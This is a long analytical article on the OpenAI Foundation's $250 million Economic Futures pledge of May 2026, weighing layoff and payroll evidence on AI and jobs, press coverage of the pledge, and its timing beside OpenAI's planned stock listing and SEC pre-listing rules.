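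Employers announced 397,755 job cuts from January to May 2026, about 3% more than the 385,859 announced in the same months of 2024. (The 2025 total was far higher because of mass layoffs by the federal government.) If AI had added tens of thousands of layoffs to the usual number, the total should have risen more, unless other causes of layoffs declined at the same time. The small increase suggests that at least some employers were citing AI for layoffs they would previously have explained another way. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that AI "isn't yet the jobpocalypse some predicted."

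### Why an employer might name AI

At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman said some companies were blaming AI for layoffs "that they would otherwise do", a practice that he and critics call "AI washing". He also said AI was really displacing some other jobs, but he did not know the proportions, Fortune (2026) reported.

Investors' reactions can encourage companies to attribute layoffs to AI. Block's shares rose by about 15% the day after its announcement, though The Star pointed out that nobody could tell how much of this was enthusiasm for AI and how much was relief at a smaller payroll. Standard Chartered's shares, however, fell by 0.5%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rejected the AI explanation in October 2025, saying that the company's large layoffs were "not even really AI-driven", at least for the time being.

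An employer can sincerely attribute layoffs to AI but make them before AI can do the work. Dorsey's letter presented a choice between cutting gradually "as this shift plays out" and acting at once, so his 4,000 layoffs were based partly on what he expected AI to do later. In a survey published by Harvard Business Review, executives described nearly all AI-related layoffs as a response to gains they had not yet seen. Kristina McElheran, a management professor at the University of Toronto, defended bold cuts, arguing that a company sometimes has to do something irreversible before its staff will accept a new direction.

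AI can also lead to layoffs without doing any of the workers' jobs, because companies may cut staff to pay for it. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 employees in spring 2026 after projecting at least $125 billion of spending on AI for the year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said layoffs can offset such costs, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Andy Challenger said of the April figures that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for them, CME Group reported.

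### Payroll data and surveys

Economists can use payroll records instead of relying on what employers say. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which was first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly handle, then compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

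They found no widespread displacement among workers as a whole. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

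Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Graduates whom software firms never hire don't appear in layoff announcements, so Challenger's figures capture little of the main harm in this study. Block's layoffs are also a poor example of that harm.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, adds that estimates that allow for overall changes in each firm's hiring had become more sensitive to the choice of method. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.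 It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, not to help them work. AI seems to me too plausible a cause to dismiss, but how much it contributed is unknown.

Nearly 90% of senior executives in a survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, said that AI had had no effect on employment, according to The American Bazaar. The survey covered thousands of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Its result fits the payroll data for workers as a whole. But executives may not notice that they are hiring fewer juniors, and the survey can miss a large effect at a few companies because a company like Block would be only one answer among thousands.

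Broader figures for office work are worse, but they are hard to attribute to AI. Employment in American finance, information and professional services fell by 2% from its peak in April 2023, while employment in all other sectors grew by 3.7%, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). The decline started only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised around it. Axios also reported that job openings for software engineers, who are among the heaviest users of AI, rose by more than 18% over the year to May 2026, while openings overall fell by 4.3%.

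Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points to a weakness in much of this research. Revelio, a workforce data firm, found slower employment growth in the occupations most exposed to AI, but its results differed when it looked at which employers had adopted the technology. Exposure is an estimate of what AI could do in a job, so a call centre can be highly exposed without using any AI.

### Call centres

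Call centres are a good test because Altman had predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", as Sellers recalled in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026).

In October 2026, five months after the pledge, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline is small but unusually persistent. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but a fall in headcount does not by itself show the cause.

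The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, was still adding outsourcing jobs in August 2026, according to Sellers. AI may even help such countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can move work abroad more easily when software reduces the language barrier. An American call centre worker could then lose a job to someone in Manila who uses AI, without any change in the global number of jobs. A decline of about 5% in nearly three years is also much smaller than "totally gone" implies.

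### Altman in May 2026

On 26 May 2026, the day before the pledge, Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that he did not expect a "jobs apocalypse". He said OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026).

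Altman gave no employment figures. His main evidence was his own experience of letting an AI answer his messages. He found that people cared about hearing from him, and he went back to writing some of the replies himself. He concluded that many jobs have a human part that AI will not replace. This argument is plausible for chief executives, whose correspondents want their attention in particular, but less reassuring for workers such as invoice processors in Chennai.

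Altman also criticised other AI companies for talking up an apocalypse. That week Chris Olah, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. Axios treated the two men as leaders of opposing camps, but Altman said that he had been right to raise the risk of mass job losses, and that it "still may" come true.

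The payroll data support Altman on employment as a whole, but they fit his example of entry-level office work less well, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the widening gap there. However, he claimed only that the losses were smaller than he had expected, and he may well have expected much larger ones.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* set these remarks beside the foundation's warning, a day later, that "the window to get this right is shorter than we're used to." The two positions differ in tone but are compatible, because Altman was describing what had happened so far and what he thought most likely, while the foundation was preparing for a range of outcomes and admitted "deep uncertainty" about the speed and extent of the change. However, the foundation also planned to support workers through near-term disruption, so it was treating some job losses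 as likely enough to spend money on immediately.

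## The pledge of 27 May 2026 and the first news reports

The OpenAI Foundation made firmer promises in its announcement about research, pilot projects and public institutions than about money for workers who had lost their jobs, but most headlines presented the $250 million as help for workers.

The foundation published the announcement on its website as *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Divya Siddarth and Wojciech Zaremba, who jointly led its economic work. Zaremba, who also ran the AI resilience programme, had moved to the foundation in March after more than a decade at the company. The two wanted researchers and governments to design and test new policies before anyone urgently needed them. The $250 million would pay for grants to other organisations, partnerships, and "direct work", meaning projects the foundation's own staff would run.

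The Economic Futures program had three areas: measuring AI's effects on the economy, supporting workers and communities through disruption in the near term, and finding ways to share AI's gains in the long term.

### Measuring where the gains go

If AI makes a company more productive, the gain can go to its workers as higher wages, to its owners as profit, to its customers as lower prices or to the government as tax. Siddarth and Zaremba called the division of this gain "a central question" and argued that existing statistics measure it poorly. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a dispute with a landlord, instead of paying a lawyer $300, may be better off. Official figures would record $300 less spent on legal services and nothing for the chatbot's advice.

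Economic growth can also hide a fall in workers' income. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays workers $60. AI then raises output to $110, but workers receive only $58. The economy has grown by 10%, while workers' income has fallen by about 3% and their share of total income has fallen from 60% to about 53%. Siddarth and Zaremba warned that in such a case gross domestic product would become a worse guide to people's welfare, and that workers might lose bargaining power. They wanted measures of what people can do and obtain, in addition to what they earn.

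They also thought that too much research asks only which tasks AI could automate. A payroll clerk whose software now prepares the payslips might lose the job, or might spend the time sorting out complaints. The outcome depends on how the employer reorganises the work, which can't be predicted from a list of automatable tasks. The foundation proposed to help build public data systems around the world, modelled on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which tracks jobs and wages, and O*NET, a US database of the tasks and skills in each occupation.

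This seems a sensible use of a charity's money. Better public data could help explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a larger gap for young workers in private payroll records than national surveys show. Such data would also be useful whether AI eliminates many jobs or few.

The foundation planned to pay for studies of how AI could help people in different countries as well, especially low- and middle-income ones.

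### Support for displaced workers

Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that people whose jobs disappear "may need" support during a job search, easier access to unemployment insurance, wider wage-loss insurance, help applying their experience to new roles, and routes into growing industries.

Wage-loss insurance is the least familiar of these. Unemployment insurance normally stops when a worker finds a job, even if the new job pays far less than the old one. Wage-loss insurance covers part of the difference. If a claims processor who earned $60,000 finds work at $40,000, a scheme that pays half the difference would add $10,000 a year. This makes it easier to accept a lower-paid job quickly, but it doesn't help someone who can't find work.

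It would also miss many of the people in the payroll study. Graduates whom no software firm has hired have no previous wage to insure and usually don't qualify for unemployment benefits. Help entering growing industries might reach them, but most items on the list are for people who have already had a job.

The whole $250 million would be enough to pay 25,000 workers that $10,000 for one year, with nothing left for administration. American employers had attributed about 49,000 job cuts to AI in the first four months of 2026. The foundation could therefore test wage-loss insurance in a few places but couldn't provide it nationwide. Siddarth and Zaremba wrote of funding "pilots at a meaningful scale", not of replacing government benefits.

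Companies often offer retraining when they replace staff with software, as Standard Chartered had the week before, but Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that traditional retraining programmes "have mixed evidence" and that a plan for AI would probably have to be broader. They wanted to judge any scheme by whether people ended up with better work, more stability and more real choices. This is a higher standard than whether people found another job, because that would count a laid-off programmer who now delivers parcels as a success.

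Other parts of the plan were less directly about lost jobs. The foundation was interested in giving workers some say over how their employers use AI, though Siddarth and Zaremba did not say whether this would happen through unions, laws or something else. It would invest in governments' ability to run programmes, because a generous benefit is of little use if claims take months to process. It would also support AI tools for people who can't easily get legal, financial or medical advice.

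Those tools could help many people, but they would also bring AI companies new users. Siddarth and Zaremba did not say whether grant recipients could build them with OpenAI's products. The foundation needed a rule on this because nearly all of its directors also sat on OpenAI's board.

Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that the foundation "will" fund evaluations, pilots and research infrastructure and invest in public institutions. They mentioned wage-loss insurance and job-search support only in a list of things that people may need, and they did not promise payments to individual workers.

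### Taxes on capital, windfalls and public wealth funds

Siddarth and Zaremba did not think these measures would be enough if automation accelerated or if much less of the economy's income went to wages. Governments often fund unemployment insurance by taxing wages, so it works when most people have jobs most of the time. If wages shrink across the economy, more people need help while there is less money to pay for it.

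For that case they wanted to study other sources of public revenue. One was shifting taxes from labour towards capital and "economic rents", which are profits from controlling something scarce, such as land or a patent, beyond what the owner would need to keep supplying it. Another was a windfall mechanism, which takes some of a company's profits above a set level. They also proposed studying public wealth funds, with Norway's and Alaska's as models.

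Norway puts the state's oil and gas income into a fund and uses some of the returns to help pay for public services. Alaska also built its fund from oil revenue, but it pays residents a yearly cash dividend. A government that set up a similar fund with AI money would have to decide whether the money should go into the budget or directly to people. Norway and Alaska already had a legal claim to the oil revenue, but private companies own the leading AI models, so a government would first need to tax those companies or acquire shares in them.

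OpenAI once had its own windfall mechanism, a cap on investors' profits, which the foundation gave up in October 2025 in exchange for its stake. Seven months later the foundation offered to pay for research into "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms", and Siddarth and Zaremba did not mention that OpenAI had abandoned one. The cap was voluntary and benefited a single charity, so it was hardly a finished model for public policy, but researchers would learn from how OpenAI set it and why it was so difficult to keep.

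Since nobody knows how fast AI will change the economy, Siddarth and Zaremba suggested that taxes and payments could adjust automatically. For example, a law could set the tax on company profits at 25% and add one percentage point for every point by which labour's share of income falls below 60%. If the share fell to 53%, the tax would rise to 32%. Legislators would not have to predict whether AI will replace workers, because the tax would rise only if income moved from wages to profits. But labour's share can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a jump in oil prices, and statisticians often revise their estimates of it. Such a tax would depend on the better measurement that the foundation also wanted to fund.

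Siddarth and Zaremba mentioned several forms in which the money could reach people: income, capital, public services, public works jobs, access to computing power and new rules for data. They preferred "durable" claims. A future government could cut a yearly cash payment fairly easily, but would find it harder to take back shares that people already own.

They called these ideas serious proposals worth studying and piloting, but did not endorse any of them. Some would be much easier to pilot than others. A city can give cash to a few thousand residents and compare them with similar people who received none. That method wouldn't work for a national tax on capital, because investors can move their money elsewhere, and a small trial would mostly measure how easily they do so.

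That may be why the foundation was particularly interested in economic simulations in which many AI agents act as workers, firms and governments. Researchers could test the same tax in thousands of simulated economies at little cost. The results would be reliable only to the extent that the agents behave like real people, and researchers couldn't check them against real data because the economies that most interest the foundation don't exist yet.

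### What the announcement left open

Siddarth and Zaremba did not name any recipients, divide the $250 million among the three areas, or give a deadline for spending it. They described what a good result for workers would be but set no targets. They expected to announce the first initiatives "later this year".

The pledge is hard to compare with other funding because it has no timetable. Spread over two years, it would be $125 million a year. Over ten years, it would be $25 million a year, less than the foundation awarded in its first round of community grants. The word "initial" suggested that more money would follow but did not commit the foundation to providing it.

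It was also unclear whether the $250 million was part of the at least $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation had promised in March or an addition that raised its total commitment. Siddarth and Zaremba did not mention the $1 billion.

The health programme had moved faster. It announced its first $100 million of grants in April, according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*, which the foundation published the week after the pledge. The economic programme was still hiring a team, so it could not reasonably have named recipients in May. Announcing the budget early let researchers and charities know they could prepare proposals.

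The foundation promised open calls for applications and asked the public to describe how AI was affecting their work and communities. This followed a recommendation by the temporary commission of 2025 that OpenAI's nonprofit consult communities about AI's effects before deciding on grants, as Fortune reported in March.

### Reuters and its reprints

Soni and Seetharaman (2026) put the pledge in the context of layoffs in their Reuters report of 27 May, *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. They included the job cuts at Block and Standard Chartered, the foundation's 26% stake, its 2025 value of $130 billion and the $1 billion promise from March, none of which were in the announcement. They did not mention OpenAI's planned listing or quote anyone outside the foundation.

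The news reports also gave details of the foundation's plans that Siddarth and Zaremba had left out or put more vaguely. Grants would go to many kinds of organisation besides nonprofits. The foundation's own team would run some programmes because it did not want only to pass donors' money to other charities.

The outdated $130 billion valuation made the pledge look slightly more generous than it was, at about 0.19% of the stake instead of 0.13%. Soni and Seetharaman did note that the valuation was from the previous year.

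Other outlets pay to republish stories from Reuters, a news agency. The Star in Malaysia ran Soni and Seetharaman's story under the Reuters headline, and WKZO, a local American radio station, also ran their text. The Indian broadcaster NDTV added a short summary at the top. Allwork.Space, a site about office work, kept the article but gave it a new subheading and a new headline, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers* (2026). At least four pages therefore looked like separate reports on the pledge but contained the same reporting.

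The Associated Press had covered the March promise differently, reporting the foundation's plans alongside complaints about data centres and electricity prices, lawsuits over chatbots and mental health, and arguments about AI in war. It also quoted Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, on how to judge the nonprofit's work. By late May, after Block's layoffs and Standard Chartered's announcement, jobs were the obvious context. An expert like Mittendorf could have asked whether the $250 million was new money and how much of it workers would receive.

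### How other outlets reported it

Quartz, PYMNTS, The American Bazaar, Crypto News Australia and Metaverse Post also wrote their own reports in the first week. With Reuters, that makes six separately written reports, all in English and several from small or specialist sites. They are too few to show how the press as a whole received the pledge, but they show what information was easy to find.

Most of the headlines were about workers. Quartz's *OpenAI Foundation is committing $250 million to help workers navigate AI disruption* (2026) nearly matched the Reuters headline but omitted the word "economies". PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI was pledging the money to "Help AI-Disrupted Workers". Lourdesamy (2026) wrote *OpenAI Foundation Launches US$250M Effort to Prepare Workers for AI Disruption* for Crypto News Australia and converted the sum to AU$350 million. Metaverse Post, in *Ambition Meets Uncertainty*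 (2026), called it a programme "For The AI Economic Shift", which was closer to the announcement.

Help for workers was one of three areas in the plan. It had no budget of its own, and it included money for governments and AI tools. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have expected the foundation to send laid-off workers cheques or pay for their courses.

In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, a technology newsletter published the following week, Heath (2026) described the pledge as "$250 million for researching 'economic futures'". This description left out the direct support, but it fits the firmest promises in the announcement better than most headlines do. Nobody outside the foundation could know which description would prove more accurate until it made its first grants.

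The articles below the headlines differed more, as a comparison of four of them shows.

| Report | Foundation's stake | Layoffs | OpenAI's listing | Statements quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and Seetharaman | 26%, worth $130 billion in 2025 | Block and Standard Chartered | Not mentioned | The foundation |
| PYMNTS | Not mentioned | Job cuts in general | Not mentioned | The foundation; Altman in Sydney |
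| The American Bazaar | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Link to an earlier story | The foundation; Altman on X |
| *Ambition Meets Uncertainty* | 26%, worth over $200 billion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The foundation; Siddarth; Zaremba; Altman's lawyers |

None of the four news reports quoted an economist, a union, a charity or a displaced worker on the pledge. Only two gave any idea of how rich the foundation was, and without that it is hard to judge whether $250 million is a lot.

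PYMNTS relied mainly on the announcement but added a summary of its own research, which found that more hourly workers in the United States were encountering AI at work before they felt financially prepared for it. PYMNTS wrote that the biggest difference might be between workers who had the resources to adapt and those who did not, which is an argument for the kind of temporary support the foundation was considering.

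The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, quoted the announcement at length, including the passages on capital taxes and wealth funds that Reuters had summarized as "new ways to distribute economic gains". It gave less information than Reuters about who was making the proposals. The article linked to a story from three days earlier about the planned listings of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, but did not itself connect the pledge with either listing.

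Reuters influenced some of these reports, but probably less than the number of reprints suggests. The first sentence of its report says that the money will help "workers and economies", a phrase that also appears in Quartz, PYMNTS and Crypto News Australia. The phrase is not in the announcement, where Siddarth and Zaremba wrote of "workers and communities". The three outlets may have borrowed it from Reuters, or the foundation may have used it in an email to journalists. If PYMNTS did borrow the phrase, it left out the more useful facts about the stake and the named employers.

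Several reporters also did not clearly distinguish the foundation from the company. The PYMNTS headline named only OpenAI, though the article's first sentence specified the nonprofit arm. The American Bazaar opened by crediting Altman with the initiative. Soni and Seetharaman wrote that OpenAI had committed the $1 billion in March "through the non-profit". The money would come from the foundation, and the company had promised none of its own revenue. The confusion is understandable, because Altman was a director of both organisations and publicised the pledge himself.

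### Metaverse Post's criticisms

Of these outlets, only Metaverse Post, a technology news site, examined the pledge critically at any length. It quoted the programme's two leaders without saying where they had made the remarks. Siddarth assumed that AI would have "a massive impact on the economy". Zaremba compared the change to the industrial revolution and thought the foundation could start preparing for it even though "we're navigating fog". Metaverse Post also reported that grants would begin within a few months, a slightly firmer timetable than the one in the announcement.

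Metaverse Post's main concern was the foundation's independence, because its ability to make grants depends on the success of the company whose technology it would be studying. The site doubted that the foundation could assess AI's harms freely or argue credibly for policies that might slow the industry's growth. It proposed judging the programme by whether the foundation would publish findings that were inconvenient for AI companies. This is a better test than the size of the pledge, and outsiders can apply it if the foundation discloses which studies it has funded, although they would find it harder to notice research that it never commissioned.

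The article reported a complaint by Elon Musk and other critics that the foundation had "yet to disburse a single grant" despite its promise in March. As written, this was wrong, since the foundation had given away about $41 million in 2025. The critics may have meant only the $1 billion promised in March, which would make the complaint more plausible. The foundation had announced $100 million for health research in April, but the announcement does not prove that any of that money had been paid out.

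Metaverse Post also wrote that the foundation had separated from OpenAI's business in 2025, but the same article later explained that the foundation could hire and fire the company's directors. It described the $25 billion commitment as money to reduce AI's negative effects, though much of it was for curing diseases. Its figure of more than $200 billion for the foundation's stake probably came from multiplying 26% by OpenAI's latest valuation without allowing for dilution.

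The article connected Musk's complaint to the lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, which the court had dismissed that month. At the trial, Altman's lawyers had repeatedly called the foundation "one of the best-funded non-profit organisations in history", and Altman hoped it might one day have trillions of dollars to spend. The foundation held about 22% of the company in ordinary stock, which would be worth $2 trillion only if OpenAI were worth about $9 trillion, more than ten times its spring valuation. OpenAI's defence had relied on how much the foundation might eventually give away, so critics could reasonably ask how much it had given so far.

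### Two details in the Reuters report

Soni and Seetharaman called the $250 million "the first such commitment from the OpenAI Foundation". The pledge was the first to set a budget specifically for AI's effects on workers and the economy, which is probably what they meant. The foundation had already promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, and had announced grants for community groups and medical research. Bloomberg Law reported in December that some of the community money went to technology workforce training for young people.

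Allwork.Space reprinted the Reuters article but dropped that qualification in a new subheading, calling the pledge the foundation's "first major funding commitment". That is false on any reasonable reading, and the article itself mentioned the $1 billion promise from two months earlier.

Soni and Seetharaman quoted the foundation as warning that the cost of getting the transition wrong "is profound", but the announcement on the foundation's website has "immense" instead of "profound". PYMNTS and Metaverse Post both quoted "immense", which also appears in a copy of Siddarth and Zaremba's text on a site that mirrors Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. The foundation may have sent reporters an earlier draft and changed the word before publishing, or Reuters may have made a mistake.

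"Profound" and "immense" mean much the same here, so the difference is useful mainly for tracing copies. The Star, WKZO and Allwork.Space, which reprinted the Reuters story, all have "profound". An outlet that quotes "immense" must have taken the sentence from another source.

### Altman's post and the online response

Altman announced the pledge on X, in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar. He wrote that AI "should dramatically increase quality of life and individual freedoms" around the world, and that the foundation's initial $250 million would go to measurement, "transition support" and new ways to share prosperity broadly.

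Altman's post did not mention job losses or workers. The phrase "transition support" covers both, but only for readers who already know what the transition is. The tone matched his reassuring remarks in Sydney the day before. However, the post gave a more balanced summary of the programme than most of the headlines, because it included all three areas and put measurement first.

Zaremba was blunter in his interview with Heath, saying that even if OpenAI made the safest models in the world, "that doesn't solve the problem of jobs [going away]" (the brackets are Heath's). He compared AI to fire and electricity, which nobody can align with human values, and concluded that society has to become resilient to the results. Heath took this to mean that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable. The comparison is weaker when applied to OpenAI's own models, because the company decides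 when to release them and the foundation's safety committee can stop it. It works better for jobs, because OpenAI could not prevent layoffs by holding back its products if employers could buy similar ones from its competitors.

There is little sign of substantial public debate about the programme's contents in its first days. The satirical site SiliconSnark joked about it in *OpenAI Just Budgeted $250 Million* (2026). The Hacker News submission of the announcement had no comments and only the one point that every submission starts with when a mirror site copied it, though that may have been only minutes after it was posted.

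## The planned stock market listing and the pledge's timing

The foundation made its pledge while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is plausible that the foundation wanted to improve the company's image before the sale, but most of the evidence for this is the timing, and the foundation had already said in March that it would spend money on jobs.

### The preparations from 20 May to 9 June

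On 20 May 2026, a week before the pledge, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was working with bankers at Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and other firms on a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. OpenAI might submit the draft to regulators as early as Friday 22 May, according to a Reuters summary by Shetti. Other news organisations then cited their own anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) gave autumn as the target for a listing, and *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing* (Shetti and Biswas, 2026) gave September as the earliest date. OpenAI told Bloomberg only that it regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options".

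The reports came two days after OpenAI defeated Musk's lawsuit, which sought to undo the company's restructuring. Altman had already called a listing the "most likely path" in autumn 2025, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April 2026 that she wanted the company "to be ready", according to AsiaOne's Associated Press report, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft registration statement that day. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had "recently" submitted its own draft, writing in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." It had not decided when to list and thought "it may be a while", because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company.

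SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was also about to list. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) added together valuations of about $1.8 trillion for SpaceX, $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. The SpaceX figure was the company's hoped-for valuation at listing, while the other two came from private funding rounds.

Analysts worried mainly about money and competition. Nate Elliott of the research firm Emarketer told the Associated Press that this was a "precarious moment" for OpenAI. ChatGPT seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI had few other places to raise the capital it needed. OpenAI had revenue of $2 billion a month in March, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), but was still losing money and had not said when it expected to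 make a profit.

Another concern was that three companies planned to list close together. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, there was "only so much capital to go around", and the last of the three to list would be badly placed to raise it. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026) mentioned fears of an AI bubble. None of these reports quoted an investor worried about public anger over jobs.

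### How a confidential filing works

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The usual form, the S-1, sets out the company's business, accounts, main shareholders and risks. In a confidential filing, the company first submits a draft, and SEC staff comment on it in private. The company can revise the draft several times, or drop the plan without showing its accounts to competitors. This confidentiality was useful to OpenAI, which had never published its accounts.

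Draft registration statements stay private only temporarily. Under the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a company must publicly file a complete registration statement, along with all its drafts, at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings at which executives and bankers present the shares to large investors. If there is no road show, the deadline is at least 15 days before the registration takes effect. The SEC's staff relaxed other parts of the procedure in 2025 but kept this rule, as the law firm WSGR noted.

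To start a road show on 8 September 2026, for example, OpenAI would have had to publish its documents by 24 August. Outsiders could then have read its accounts for the first time and compared the final documents with the drafts. They would probably also have learned when OpenAI submitted the first draft.

### What a company may say before it lists

American law also limits publicity before a listing, so that investors rely on the registration statement rather than advertising. Section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933 prohibits offers of shares before the company files that statement. Lawyers call a violation "gun-jumping". According to Pillsbury's *SEC Adopts Rule 163B Permitting All Issuers to Test the Waters*, the SEC and the courts define an offer broadly, as any communication meant to stimulate market interest in the planned sale or the company. A chief executive who predicted on television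 that the shares would double would clearly break the rule. An advertising campaign promoting the company's prospects might also break it, even without mentioning shares.

Submitting a confidential draft does not lift this ban, because the SEC does not count the draft as a filing. The ban therefore applied to OpenAI on 27 May whether or not it had submitted its draft by then.

Several exemptions let a company keep operating normally:

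- Rule 135 allows a short notice that a company plans to sell shares. Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on it for their June announcements.
- Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing if they don't mention the share sale, according to LegalFix's *Exemption from section 5(c) of the Act for certain communications*. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop anyone from redistributing them during the last 30 days.
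- Rule 169, in the government's online code of federal regulations (eCFR), covers factual business information that a company regularly publishes for customers and suppliers. OpenAI could go on advertising ChatGPT, for instance, if it did so in much the same way as before.
- Rule 163B allows private conversations with large institutional investors, to find out whether they would be interested.

The SEC was reviewing these rules when the foundation made its pledge, so they still applied. On 26 May, the day before the pledge, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said at Stanford University that he would welcome changes to the gun-jumping rules, which had gone more than 20 years without an update, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). The SEC invited comments until 27 July, as freewritings.law's *Chair Atkins Previews Additional Potential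 IPO and Communications Rules Changes* (2026) noted.

### Whether the limits apply to the foundation

According to Pillsbury's summary, the ban on early offers applies to "any person, directly or indirectly", so the foundation's charitable status would not allow it to advertise OpenAI's shares. But neither Rule 163A nor Rule 169 mentions a charity that controls the company, so whether they cover the foundation depends on the general definitions.

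The pledge was probably not an offer of stock. Siddarth and Zaremba did not mention OpenAI's shares, finances or planned listing, and discussing wage-loss insurance is unlikely to create demand for stock.

If the SEC disagreed, the exemptions would apply only if the company or its representative had authorised the announcement beforehand, because they cover statements made "by or on behalf of" the company. Such approval is plausible, since nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board and Altman publicised the pledge himself. In that case Rule 163A would probably protect the announcement, because it didn't mention a share sale and a company hoping to list in September would not normally file publicly until August. Rule 169 fits less well, because the announcement was mostly about public policy rather than the company's business.

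Whether a statement is legally an offer depends partly on its purpose. An email from an OpenAI executive saying that the pledge would help sell shares would therefore have created a serious legal problem for the company. Executives preparing a listing know this and write carefully, so the lack of such an email would not prove much.

### Who made the claim

Few named critics have called the pledge publicity for the listing. One newsletter alert implied a connection by saying that the pledge coincided with the confidential filing, but it didn't argue for one. None of the four news reports compared earlier made that argument either.

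Named critics made similar complaints, but not about the pledge. Bracy's complaint, made before the pledge, concerned the foundation's independence rather than a particular announcement. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime AI commentator, accused Anthropic of trying to "curry public favor". His complaint comes closest to the claim about OpenAI.

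Anthropic, which was preparing to list as soon as the following month, had just promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. Jay Ritter, who directs the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement would help potential investors "know what they're buying." His point doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, because the foundation already owned its shares and OpenAI was not giving up any of its own. Marcus's accusation is therefore easier to support for Anthropic's fund than for the foundation's pledge.

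The newsletter's claim about the date is unproven. OpenAI disclosed the filing 12 days after the pledge and said only that it was recent. If the Journal's sources were right about the earliest date, OpenAI submitted its draft between 22 May and 8 June. On 1 June, UPI's *Anthropic confidentially files for initial public offering* (2026) still described OpenAI as preparing to file, as did Tech Times' *OpenAI Targets An IPO As Soon As September* (2026) on 7 June. Both may have relied on the reports from May. Dina's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026) dated the submission to 8 June, but OpenAI's word "recently" does not support that date.

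The pledge's exact date matters less than the newsletter implied. The planned listing had been in the news for a week before the pledge, and the directors who sat on both boards almost certainly knew about it earlier. If they wanted good publicity before the listing, they did not need to announce the pledge on the day the lawyers submitted a draft.

### Evidence for the claim

OpenAI had an obvious reason to want goodwill on jobs. Soni and Seetharaman wrote that AI tools able to automate work such as coding had "sparked fears of widespread job losses", though they cited no polling. Standard Chartered's chief executive had caused an outcry over AI and layoffs the week before the pledge. The foundation announced its budget months before it could name a recipient. That gave applicants time to prepare, but announcing early also brings favourable headlines before there are results to judge.

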